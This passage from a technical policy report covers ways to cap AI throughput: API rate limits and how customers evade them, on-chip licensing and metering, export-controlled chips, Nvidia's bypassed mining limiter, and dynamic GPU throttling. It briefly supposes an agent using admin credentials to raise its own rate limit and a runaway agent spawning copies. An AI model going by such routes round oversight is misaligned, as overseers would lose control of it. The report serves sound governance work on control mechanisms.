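The length of a model's reasoning can vary widely if nobody controls it. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 500 mathematics problems. Its 100 shortest responses averaged 263 tokens and its 100 longest averaged 24,389, more than ninety times as many. A token budget based on the average task would be far too large for some of these problems and far too small for others.

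In their title, "thinking speed" means how concisely a model reasons, not its serial speed. They first shortened the reasoning by making the model begin with the word "To", which often opened its short answers. Across four tests, this cut the length by a factor of 5.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but they kept only 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy, respectively.

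Lin and colleagues then tried a more gradual method. They found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguished brief reasoning from long reasoning, and added some of it at every token to make the model more concise. At matched lengths, models were on average 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate with this method than with budget forcing, which stops the reasoning at a chosen point and makes the model give its final answer.

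Budget forcing is cruder than steering, but it has an advantage for enforcing a cap because it stops the reasoning at a known number of tokens. Steering's effect on length varied between models, so the same amount might cut one model's output much more than another's. An operator could combine the two by steering the model towards concise reasoning and imposing a hard limit in case that fails. Lin and colleagues tested fairly small open-weight models, so their figures may not hold for today's largest ones, but with those models too, only budget forcing would guarantee a maximum length.

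#### How agent software can overspend

A budget for a whole task usually depends on the software that runs the agents, because the model receives only what that software sends it. Agents running at once can far exceed the budget if the software checks it before counting the tokens their requests will use. Suppose a task has used 9.9 million of its 10 million output tokens. If a hundred agents check the total at the same moment and each send a request that may produce 128,000 tokens, the task could finish with 22.7 million tokens, more than twice its budget.

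The software can prevent this by reserving the maximum for each request before it starts, then returning whatever the model didn't use. OpenAI's rate limits similarly count the maximum output a customer asks for, even if the answer is shorter, while Anthropic's count only the output its model produces. Counting the maximum sometimes stops work that would have fitted the budget, but it is better suited to a cap that must hold.

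Retries can also push usage over a budget. If an application tries each request up to six times, and the software library it calls makes three attempts each time, one request could become 18. OpenAI warns developers about nested retries and advises them to limit both the number of attempts and the total time. Attempts that the provider rejects immediately don't generate text, but if an answer breaks off halfway and the software starts it again, the model writes the first half twice. The budget should therefore count every attempt, including failed ones.

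Providers offer limits that are enforced outside the agent's own software. A company can divide its Anthropic account into workspaces, or its OpenAI account into projects, and give each a spending limit. If the company puts one agent in each workspace or project, the provider will enforce the agent's budget even if the company's software fails. But Anthropic lets administrators change a workspace's rate limits through software. An agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to raise its own rate limit, although the limit for the whole organisation would still apply.

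Hard limits may also act too slowly in an emergency. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that changes to spending limits can take time to apply. If someone noticed a runaway agent and lowered its spending limit, the agent might keep working until the change took effect. Suspending its API access would be a better emergency measure.

### How customers exceed a cap

The easiest way to exceed a cap is to use several allowances that the provider counts separately. Anthropic sets separate limits for Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and several other models. A Start-tier customer using every model in the published table at once could generate more than 3 million output tokens per minute, about eight times the limit for Opus 5.5 alone. Anthropic's fast mode and its batch service, which processes large jobs that don't need an immediate answer, also have their own limits. Google Cloud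 likewise applies its throughput thresholds to each model separately.

A customer can also evade a cap by opening several accounts. Identity checks make this harder, but a provider would still need to look for accounts that behave like one customer. Signs might include shared payment details, nearly identical prompts and traffic that moves to another account whenever one reaches its limit. A large company with several independent teams could innocently produce some of the same signs, so the provider would have to investigate before treating them as evasion.

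Splitting use among providers is harder to detect. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra directly and Amazon sells it with a separate quota, while services such as Vercel's can send each request to any of several providers. Every provider could enforce its own limit while the customer used several times the intended amount. The total would appear in the customer's bills, but no provider could see it in its logs. A regulator would have to collect usage records from all the providers and match customers' identities, which would also give it a great deal of private information.

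Bursts don't show up in ordinary totals. A customer who uses all 600 tokens in the first second of a minute has the same per-minute total as one who uses 10 every second. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know when the model generated each token, or at least how long each response took. To check an inference budget, an auditor could look for unusually many tasks that end just below the ceiling and pass their results to one another, which would suggest that somebody was splitting a large job to get more than one budget.

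### Ansari's assessment of rate limiting

Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares rate limiting with 19 other ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run. The study relies on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, covering the first three in detail and Amazon more briefly. Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale:

- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
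- Near-term: the technology exists, but providers need roughly two to three years to integrate it or expand its use.
- Requires research and development: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the idea has no working commercial version.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including rate limiting, are rated as currently deployable. This means only that the basic technology is in commercial use, not that a regulator could rely on the mechanism to restrain someone who wants to evade it.

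Ansari considers evasion separately and distinguishes four kinds of adversary: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. Each has one of three levels of capability, which gives twelve cases. Ansari judges rate limiting adequate in two, partly effective in four and not applicable in six.

Rate limiting doesn't apply to half of the cases in the study. For example, a limit on customers does little against a company running its own model. A mechanism can't get a bad rating for a case it doesn't apply to, so rate limiting looks more effective than it is when judged by its lack of "inadequate" ratings, which it shares with only one other mechanism.

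API limits have the advantage of operating outside the model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it. A customer who retrains a model to ignore its safety training is still subject to the provider's rate limit, as long as the model runs on the provider's servers.

The ratings are largely Ansari's own judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, giving five the same rating as Ansari and two a rating one step more cautious. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted less than larger disagreements and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be precise, as Ansari acknowledges. The second person did not rate the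 twelve adversary cases, which take more judgement and matter more for deciding whether a cap would hold.

### The provider's own use

Customer limits don't restrict the company that runs the model, and this is their biggest gap. A provider doesn't need to buy access to its own servers, and its engineers can exempt any internal system from the limits. Ansari finds that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable deployer with the resources of a state. Such a deployer can change the software, the logs and the numbers it reports.

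Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at a time on one internal platform, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. If each agent wrote continuously at 52 tokens per second, they would produce about 94 million tokens per minute, 47 times the output limit for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Scale tier. The real figure is probably much lower, because agents spend much of their time waiting for tools and test results. Even at a tenth of that output, reading everything the agents wrote would take about 88,000 people reading eight hours a day.

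Internal agents may be doing the work that most worries supporters of a cap, such as developing the next generation of AI. A strict limit on customers could even speed up this work. If customers may use only half as much as before, the provider can use the freed chips for its own research, unless the law limits internal research computation.

A provider could apply the same kind of limiter to its own agents. This would help contain an agent that started thousands of copies of itself by mistake, and a separate safety team could hold the authority to raise the limit. But the provider's management could overrule that team, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Internal work produces no customer invoices, so an inspector would have to compare the tokens the provider bills for with the computation its data centres perform, and ask what the unbilled computation was for.

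## Metering and licensing computation on the chip

A limit built into a chip applies to everyone who uses the chip, including the AI company that owns it. Such limits are a type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in a chip or its enclosure that reports on or restricts what the chip does. The mechanisms most relevant to a throughput cap count a chip's operations and stop the chip when it reaches the number its licence permits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licensing as a possible future step, for use if the risks of AI warrant it or when governments deal with less trusted actors.

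### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a licensing circuit in enough detail to estimate its size. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block takes over a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and does that job only while it has permission. The permission works like this:

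1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that particular nonce, and sends the licence back.
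4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so nobody can learn how to forge licences by taking the chip apart.
5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

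Petrie makes "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. After that many, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched an old one would still be only about 1 in 10^25.

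The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The other parts are small, so Petrie estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari considers this budget tight because smartcards and payment terminals have needed extra circuitry to resist physical attacks. But even if that circuitry made every block four times as large, the blocks would use about 2% of the chip's transistors.

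The design is hard to defeat because each chip contains many blocks. An attacker in computer security usually has to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, then do the same on the next chip. Petrie aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Chips could also contain several kinds of block with different cryptography, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock them all.

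### From an allowance to a rate cap

Petrie designed an off-switch, which decides whether a chip may run at all. The same allowance can also limit how fast it runs on average. If the authoriser issues one licence for A operations every T seconds, then over the long run:

average rate ≤ A ÷ T

Suppose a regulator wants to hold a chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP/s to 10% of that rate, with a new licence every minute. Each licence would allow 10^14 × 60 = 6 × 10^15 FLOP. The chip could use it up in six seconds at full speed, then wait 54 seconds for the next licence. The operator could get 12 consecutive seconds at full speed by using one licence at the end of its minute and the next as soon as it arrived.

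The bursts would be much longer if licences accumulated. Petrie's blocks add each new licence to the remaining allowance, and the paper gives no ceiling. An operator could leave the chip idle for a week while collecting a licence every minute, then run it at full speed for 16.8 hours. The long-run average would still be 10%, but supervisors would face an unrestricted system for most of a day of the operator's choosing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note a similar risk for licences that run for a set number of chip cycles, because an idle chip saves them up. They suggest requiring usage reports.

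A rate cap could prevent most of this stockpiling if each new licence replaced the old allowance instead of adding to it. The operator could still keep one unused licence for as long as they liked. To prevent that, licences would have to expire at a set time, so the chip would need a clock its owner couldn't tamper with.

#### What short licences cost

Shorter licences mean shorter bursts, but also many more licences. The table assumes a 10% limit and a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks that need their own licences.

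| Licence length | Time at full speed per licence | Licences to sign per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.1 seconds | 1 billion |
| 1 minute | 6 seconds | 17 million |
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 280,000 |
| 1 day | 2.4 hours | 12,000 |
| 90 days | 9 days | 130 |

Short licences also make the data centre depend on its connection to the authoriser. With one-minute licences, a network fault would stop every chip within about a minute. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore contact or, in an emergency, to deliver licences by satellite link or on a storage device. But a chip with a one-day licence could run at full speed throughout an hour-long crisis, so the licence would be a poor rate cap in that case.

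Nonces also cause difficulty for data centres that deliberately stay offline. Each nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at every renewal, and an operator might worry about stolen data being hidden in that traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing licences in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A diode wouldn't work with random nonces, because the chip has to send them out. It might work with an alternative block that Petrie describes, which forms each nonce from its identity number and a count of the licences it has used, because the authoriser could predict the nonces without hearing from the chip.

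A chip could avoid the trade-off between bursts and reliability by enforcing the rate itself. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a slow process that signs a licence containing a budget and an expiry date, and a fast process on the device that meters each use and stops when the budget is used up or the licence expires. If the licence also set a refill rate, the chip could use a token bucket like those providers use for their APIs. A one-day licence might then add 10^11 FLOP to the allowance every millisecond, with a small maximum balance. The chip would still average 10% of full speed, but its bursts would last milliseconds. Chip designers already know how to build such limiters, and Ma and Forzani use one in their design for dynamic throttling, which slows a chip by degrees.

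#### What the counter would slow

A limit on arithmetic slows some tasks more than others. The example server in the first section needed less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity to write a single stream at its maximum of 650 tokens per second. If a regulator held the server to 10% of that capacity, one user's stream could continue at the same speed. When the server was handling many users at once, the limit would cap its total output at about 8,200 tokens per second. Reading a prompt of 100,000 tokens would take about 12 seconds instead of just over one, provided the limiter smoothed out bursts.

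To hold that single stream to human reading speed, the regulator would have to limit the server to about one fifteen-thousandth of its capacity. With one-minute licences, even that limit would barely slow the writing, because each licence would cover about 320 tokens, which the server could write in half a second. An operation counter is therefore better suited to capping total throughput than serial speed.

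The regulator would also have to convert the blocks' counts into FLOP. A block counts only the operations that pass through it, and the amount of other work the chip does per counted operation varies by program. An operator could rewrite a program to use the counted parts of the chip as little as possible. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout and making sure that every computational path goes through several blocks.

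### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A limit on each chip doesn't limit a whole system, because the operator can add more chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that can count operations across a cluster. Each AI chip, or group of chips, sits in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small, separate processor whose design is publicly available. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can monitor what goes in and out, sign statements about it and, if its owner or a government wants, block work that breaks a rule.

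The rules are software, so the people in charge can change them. One rule might require a licence for any job that uses more than a certain amount of computation. The proposal suggests that the guarantee processor could stop the AI chip unless it received regular updates, perhaps every three months, so an operator couldn't keep an old, looser rule in force for longer.

#### Counting across chips

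Adding up the work of several chips is hard because they pass results back and forth. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If each chip kept a single running total, the second would count 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting the first 2,000 operations twice.

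To prevent double counting, each guarantee processor would keep a list with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Whenever a chip sent data, its guarantee processor would send the list too. The receiving chip's guarantee processor would compare the two lists and keep the higher number for each chip. In the example, both lists would end up with 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, a total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

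This is close to what Aguirre's accounting rules require. The list gives a total, which suits his cap on total computation. For his rate cap, a guarantee processor could divide the increase in the total by the time elapsed. The result would be slightly out of date, because a chip can count other chips' work only when their data arrives.

An operator could hide earlier computation by exporting a result and bringing it back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors check where outside data came from, or that the system delay it. They estimate that if a cluster stopped at 10^26 FLOP and delayed outside data by three months, an operator who kept restarting the work would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

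A delay of months might work for training, but a chatbot has to read its users' messages immediately. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data and record the running total. But small amounts may be enough to coordinate AI agents. A message of 1,000 tokens takes up only about four kilobytes, so two clusters could divide a job between them and exchange instructions while each counted only its own work.

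#### The enclosure

The guarantee processor is useful only if the owner can't disconnect it from the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion, for example through a break in a mesh of fine wires, and wipes its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. It needs a battery to keep working if someone cuts the power.

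Companies already sell small security devices with such enclosures, and there is no publicly known case of anyone breaking the best of them. AI chips are harder to enclose because each one can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

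### The counters already in current chips

A cheaper approach would use counters that chips already contain. Nvidia's H100 can track its FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. A report by RAND, a research institute, suggests adding logic that would let a licence cap these counters, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In a related RAND proposal, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of normal performance instead of stopping.

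The weakness is that Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find problems, and people can access them through firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Chips normally check that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before running it, but Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access to the chip can sometimes disrupt that check.

| Design | What does the counting | Main advantage | Main weakness |
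|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | No single circuit to disable | Each block has little room for physical protection |
| Guarantee processor | One separate processor in a secure enclosure | Can count across chips and accept new rules | One successful attack could defeat it |
| Existing counters | Counters and firmware already in the chip | Cheapest and probably quickest | The owner may be able to interfere with them |

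Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. This division seems sensible for a cap too. A cloud company that falsified its counters would risk prosecution and would need its engineers to keep quiet, while a government that did the same might have little to fear from its own courts.

### How soon it could work

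Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The hardware mechanisms Ansari considers usable today mostly monitor computing from outside the chip or control who gets it. They include cloud billing records, power measurements, inspections and export controls.

In earlier work cited by Ansari, Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If companies started in late 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread enough some time between 2032 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier AI development. They thought that adding the processors to existing hardware might take only two to four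 years if it went smoothly. One option for doing so is to replace the network card that connects chips to the rest of a data centre.

Older chips would keep working long after that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any such scheme during a long transition. This would undermine a limit on speed more than a limit on the largest training runs, which need the newest chips in huge numbers. An H100 has about a thousand times the arithmetic capacity that the earlier example model needed to write at human reading speed, so a few thousand old chips could support a lot of fast AI work.

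#### A working gate on a small chip

In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built and tested a system close to the licensing half of these designs. It runs on an inexpensive type of chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Such chips often combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator that multiplies matrices, which is most of the work in running a language model. Normally the accelerator runs any job the processor's software sends it. El-Hadedy put a gate between the two that lets through only jobs a separate authority has approved.

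The authority encrypts the complete job, including the size of the matrices and the memory addresses, together with a sequence number. The gate checks all of it before releasing any part. It accepts only a sequence number higher than any it has accepted before, and it marks the approval as used before it starts the job. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass through the model, which took 210 jobs.

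The gate doesn't measure or limit a rate, but each approved job specifies the dimensions of its matrices, so the authority could calculate the FLOP for each job and stop approving jobs once their total reached a limit. The design assumes that the processor's software may be hostile, as it might be if an AI agent took over the computer it runs on. The gate would protect less against a hostile owner, because El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope and assumes that someone trustworthy controls the gate's key, resets and configuration. It would also need much more development before it could handle a data-centre chip.

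### Back doors and control of the keys

Nvidia, whose cooperation would matter most, has rejected chips that others can shut down. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He pointed out that they run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes him calling such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to read users' messages.

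Nvidia was also trying to reassure China. It had made the H20 chip for Chinese data centres to comply with American export controls. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a back door. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* adds that the regulator demanded documentation of the alleged feature. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. Chinese officials were suspicious of a chip without a declared off-switch, so they would probably be more suspicious of one that needed regular permission from abroad. The same suspicion could affect milder measures such as the US Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips, not their speed.

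Supporters of these mechanisms have a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but whoever signs the licences would still have the power to stop the chips. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that any country can inspect it and compare it with chips taken at random from the factory. They also keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. However, if a chip needs a licence every week, the signer can shut it down within a week by not issuing a new one.

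#### Sharing the keys

Anyone who stole the keys that sign licences could issue unlimited licences, and if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Separate keys for each batch are especially important in this design because the public keys are part of the circuit and nobody can replace them after a theft, whereas a guarantee processor could accept new keys through an update.

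Petrie and Aarne describe a rule under which an update takes effect only if k out of n named parties sign it. This protects against both theft and abuse, but more protection against one means less against the other. If five of seven countries must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any three countries can block a change. If all seven must sign, any one country can block a change. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within an agreed range. Changing the value of a throughput cap would fit the second category.

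When licences also need several signatures, a deadlock among the signatories could stop the chips. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback that lets chips keep running at reduced performance and that no later update can remove. It would also limit the damage a hostile majority could do. But if the guaranteed speed is too high, the rules become much less effective, and engineers couldn't fix a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

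Shared control, in which several parties must approve, is the most convincing reply to the fear that one government would control everyone's chips, but it is even less developed than the chips. Ansari rates it as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one party doesn't respond. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would refuse to give others that much leverage.

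#### When tamper evidence is enough

No physical protection is perfect, so Ansari recommends judging it according to who might attack it. A company that wants to avoid licence fees will give up if cheating costs more than complying. A state can probably break into individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be expensive and hard to hide. Ansari therefore proposes making sure that cheating leaves evidence, the standard that international inspectors use for nuclear material.

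That standard suits a limit on how much computation goes into a model over several months, because inspectors may find the broken seals before the work is finished. It is much weaker for a cap meant to give people time in a crisis. If an operator removes the limiter and runs the system at full speed for a day, inspectors will find out only after the cap was needed. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip as soon as someone broke in, and an accidental trigger could destroy working hardware.

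## Building or switching chips to run slower

A manufacturer can limit a chip's speed before sale, either in its circuits or in its firmware, so that the chip doesn't need a meter or a licence. Nvidia has sold chips with both kinds of limit, once to satisfy American export rules and once to discourage cryptocurrency miners. A more flexible design would let someone slow a chip while it runs, but researchers have tested it only in simulation.

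### Chips built for export

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a seller needed a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds at once, and the government would refuse most applications. One threshold was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, not counting traffic with memory chips. The other was a score for arithmetic:

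score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches by performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion per second and scores about 16,000.

The rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by keeping its chips below one of them, and it chose to slow the interconnect. The A800, its Chinese version of the A100, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. For the H800, the Chinese version of the H100, Nvidia cut the rate by about half, according to a Reuters source cited by Fudzilla. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a reversible software setting would not have been enough.

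Slower links delay the exchange of results between chips but do not slow each chip's arithmetic. Suppose each step of a training run takes 8 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of exchange. Cutting the links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second lengthens the exchange to 1.5 seconds, so the step takes 9.5 seconds instead of 9, about 6% longer. If the chips can calculate while they exchange data, the slowdown is even smaller.

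American officials soon decided the limit was too weak. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they believed the modified chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". This was an unmeasured judgement by an agency justifying a stricter rule, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. The limit would have mattered even less for running a model small enough to fit on one chip, because copies of the model on separate chips need to exchange almost no data.

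In October 2023, the government dropped the interconnect threshold and restricted any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also restricted chips that scored at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. A chip that scored 2,000 on 300 square millimetres would have a density of about 6.7, so it would need a licence. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that officials wanted to stop buyers from simply purchasing more of the smaller chips.

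*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls alone don't prevent buyers from pooling weaker chips. Ten chips scoring just below 1,600 can do about as much arithmetic as one H100, though they would take up more space and probably use more power.

Neither set of thresholds limited how fast a chip could read its own memory, which largely determines how fast it can write a single stream of text. Suppose each of the eight chips in the first section's example server could do only 300 trillion operations per second but had the same memory. The server would take about 4 seconds instead of just over 1 to read a prompt of 100,000 tokens. But it could still write up to 650 tokens per second for one user, because that takes less than 3% of its remaining arithmetic capacity. Export limits of this kind can make a large system more expensive, but they are a poor way to keep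 one copy of a model near human speed.

A fixed limit also affects only future sales, so buyers have a reason to stock up before it begins. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a suggestion that it should have delayed its 2022 rule, partly because six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile supercomputer parts.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

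In 2021, Nvidia capped throughput on a consumer product. Ethereum miners earned cryptocurrency by making graphics cards repeat one kind of calculation as fast as possible, and they were buying cards that gamers wanted. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect this calculation and cut the hash rate, the number of these calculations per second, by around 50%. Nvidia also launched a separate line of chips for professional miners.

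The limiter was in the driver, the software that operates the card, and the card checked that each driver carried Nvidia's signature. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia published a Windows test driver with part of the limiting code missing, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. The driver had no expiry date, and Nvidia could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

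Nvidia soon extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which began shipping in late May. Wuebbling made clear in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people already owned kept their full speed. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, the new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, so owners couldn't go back to software written before the limit.

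This version held for about three months before mining software partly bypassed it, restoring about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, nearly a year after the cards went on sale, the mining company NiceHash claimed to have removed the limit completely on some models, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). An RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million hashes per second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

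Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) compared the old and new drivers on a similar cryptocurrency and found that the new one raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 75 million to over 103 million per second. In this test, the limiter had still been cutting the card's mining speed by more than a quarter for anyone who hadn't bypassed it.

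Miners had a strong incentive to defeat the limiter. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed could earn around $5 a day in profit, or about $5,000 a day for a miner with a thousand cards. Once one group had written software that bypassed the limit, other miners could download it, so the bypass could spread more easily than a physical attack on a chip's circuits.

The limiter also had to detect the work it was meant to slow, and miners could still produce some other cryptocurrencies at full speed. A similar limiter for AI would have to distinguish AI work from scientific simulations and graphics, even when the chip's owner tried to disguise the AI work. Limiting everything the chip does avoids that problem but also slows harmless work.

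### Throttling a chip while it runs

In a July 2026 study, Ma and Forzani looked for a response between leaving an AI system alone and shutting it down, for cases where an operator suspects it is misbehaving but can't be sure. With dynamic throttling, the operator could halve the system's speed while investigating and restore it if the suspicion proved wrong. Other programs on the chip could keep running.

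They focused on how the chip moves data. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). In a GPU, data passes from main memory through a second-level cache, a faster store that the whole chip shares. Each of the chip's many cores, which do the arithmetic, also has its own small store called shared memory. Slowing any of these stages can leave the cores waiting for data.

The researchers used a simulator that models an Nvidia A100 one clock cycle at a time. They ran matrix multiplications using highly optimised kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. One multiplication was typical of prefill, with 4,096 tokens processed together, and the other was typical of decode, with 128. They tested ten possible controls on both, gradually reducing each resource to an eighth of normal or increasing its delay eightfold.

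They chose four. For each, the table gives the loss of speed at the strongest setting and the number of flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) that the control would add to the chip.

| Control | How it works | Prefill | Decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Stops the chip from putting new data into part of the cache | −80% | −3% | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | Holds each request for extra cycles before the cache handles it | −3% | −80% | 10,680 |
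| Cache bandwidth | Makes each section of the cache wait between replies | −66% | −19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory port rate | Lets each core use fewer parts of its shared memory at once | −63% | −17% | None |

All four adapt methods that chip designers already use for other purposes. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, the largest control would need about 320,000 transistors, a tiny fraction of the tens of billions on a chip.

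#### Why prefill and decode need different controls

In prefill, the chip uses the same data for many tokens, so it benefits from keeping that data in the cache. With a smaller cache, it has to fetch the data from main memory repeatedly. Memory delays matter little because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits.

A smaller cache, by contrast, hardly matters for decode, because the chip does little with each piece of data before it needs the next. But the chip also has little other work to do during a delay, so each delay adds to the time it takes to write a token.

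Choosing the wrong control can therefore leave an AI system running at nearly full speed. Suppose a model takes 2 seconds to read a prompt and 18 seconds to write its answer. If the operator cuts the cache to an eighth, reading takes 10 seconds but writing still takes less than 19, so the job takes only 43% longer. If the operator increases the cache latency eightfold instead, writing takes 90 seconds and the job takes more than four and a half times as long. For a system that reads long documents and writes short replies, cutting the cache would work better.

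How well each control works also depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. When the researchers varied this number from 128 to 4,096, the latency control worked best at the low end and the other three at the high end, with the change coming between 512 and 1,024. A busy server writing for a thousand users at once may therefore respond to the controls more like one that is reading, and an operator might need more than one control to slow it reliably.

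In the simulation, most pairs of controls slowed the chip less than they would have if they acted independently, because both restricted similar parts of its work. Two independent controls that each halve the speed would together cut it to a quarter. A few pairs, such as a smaller cache with slower main memory during prefill, slowed the chip more than independent controls would.

#### Speed and side effects

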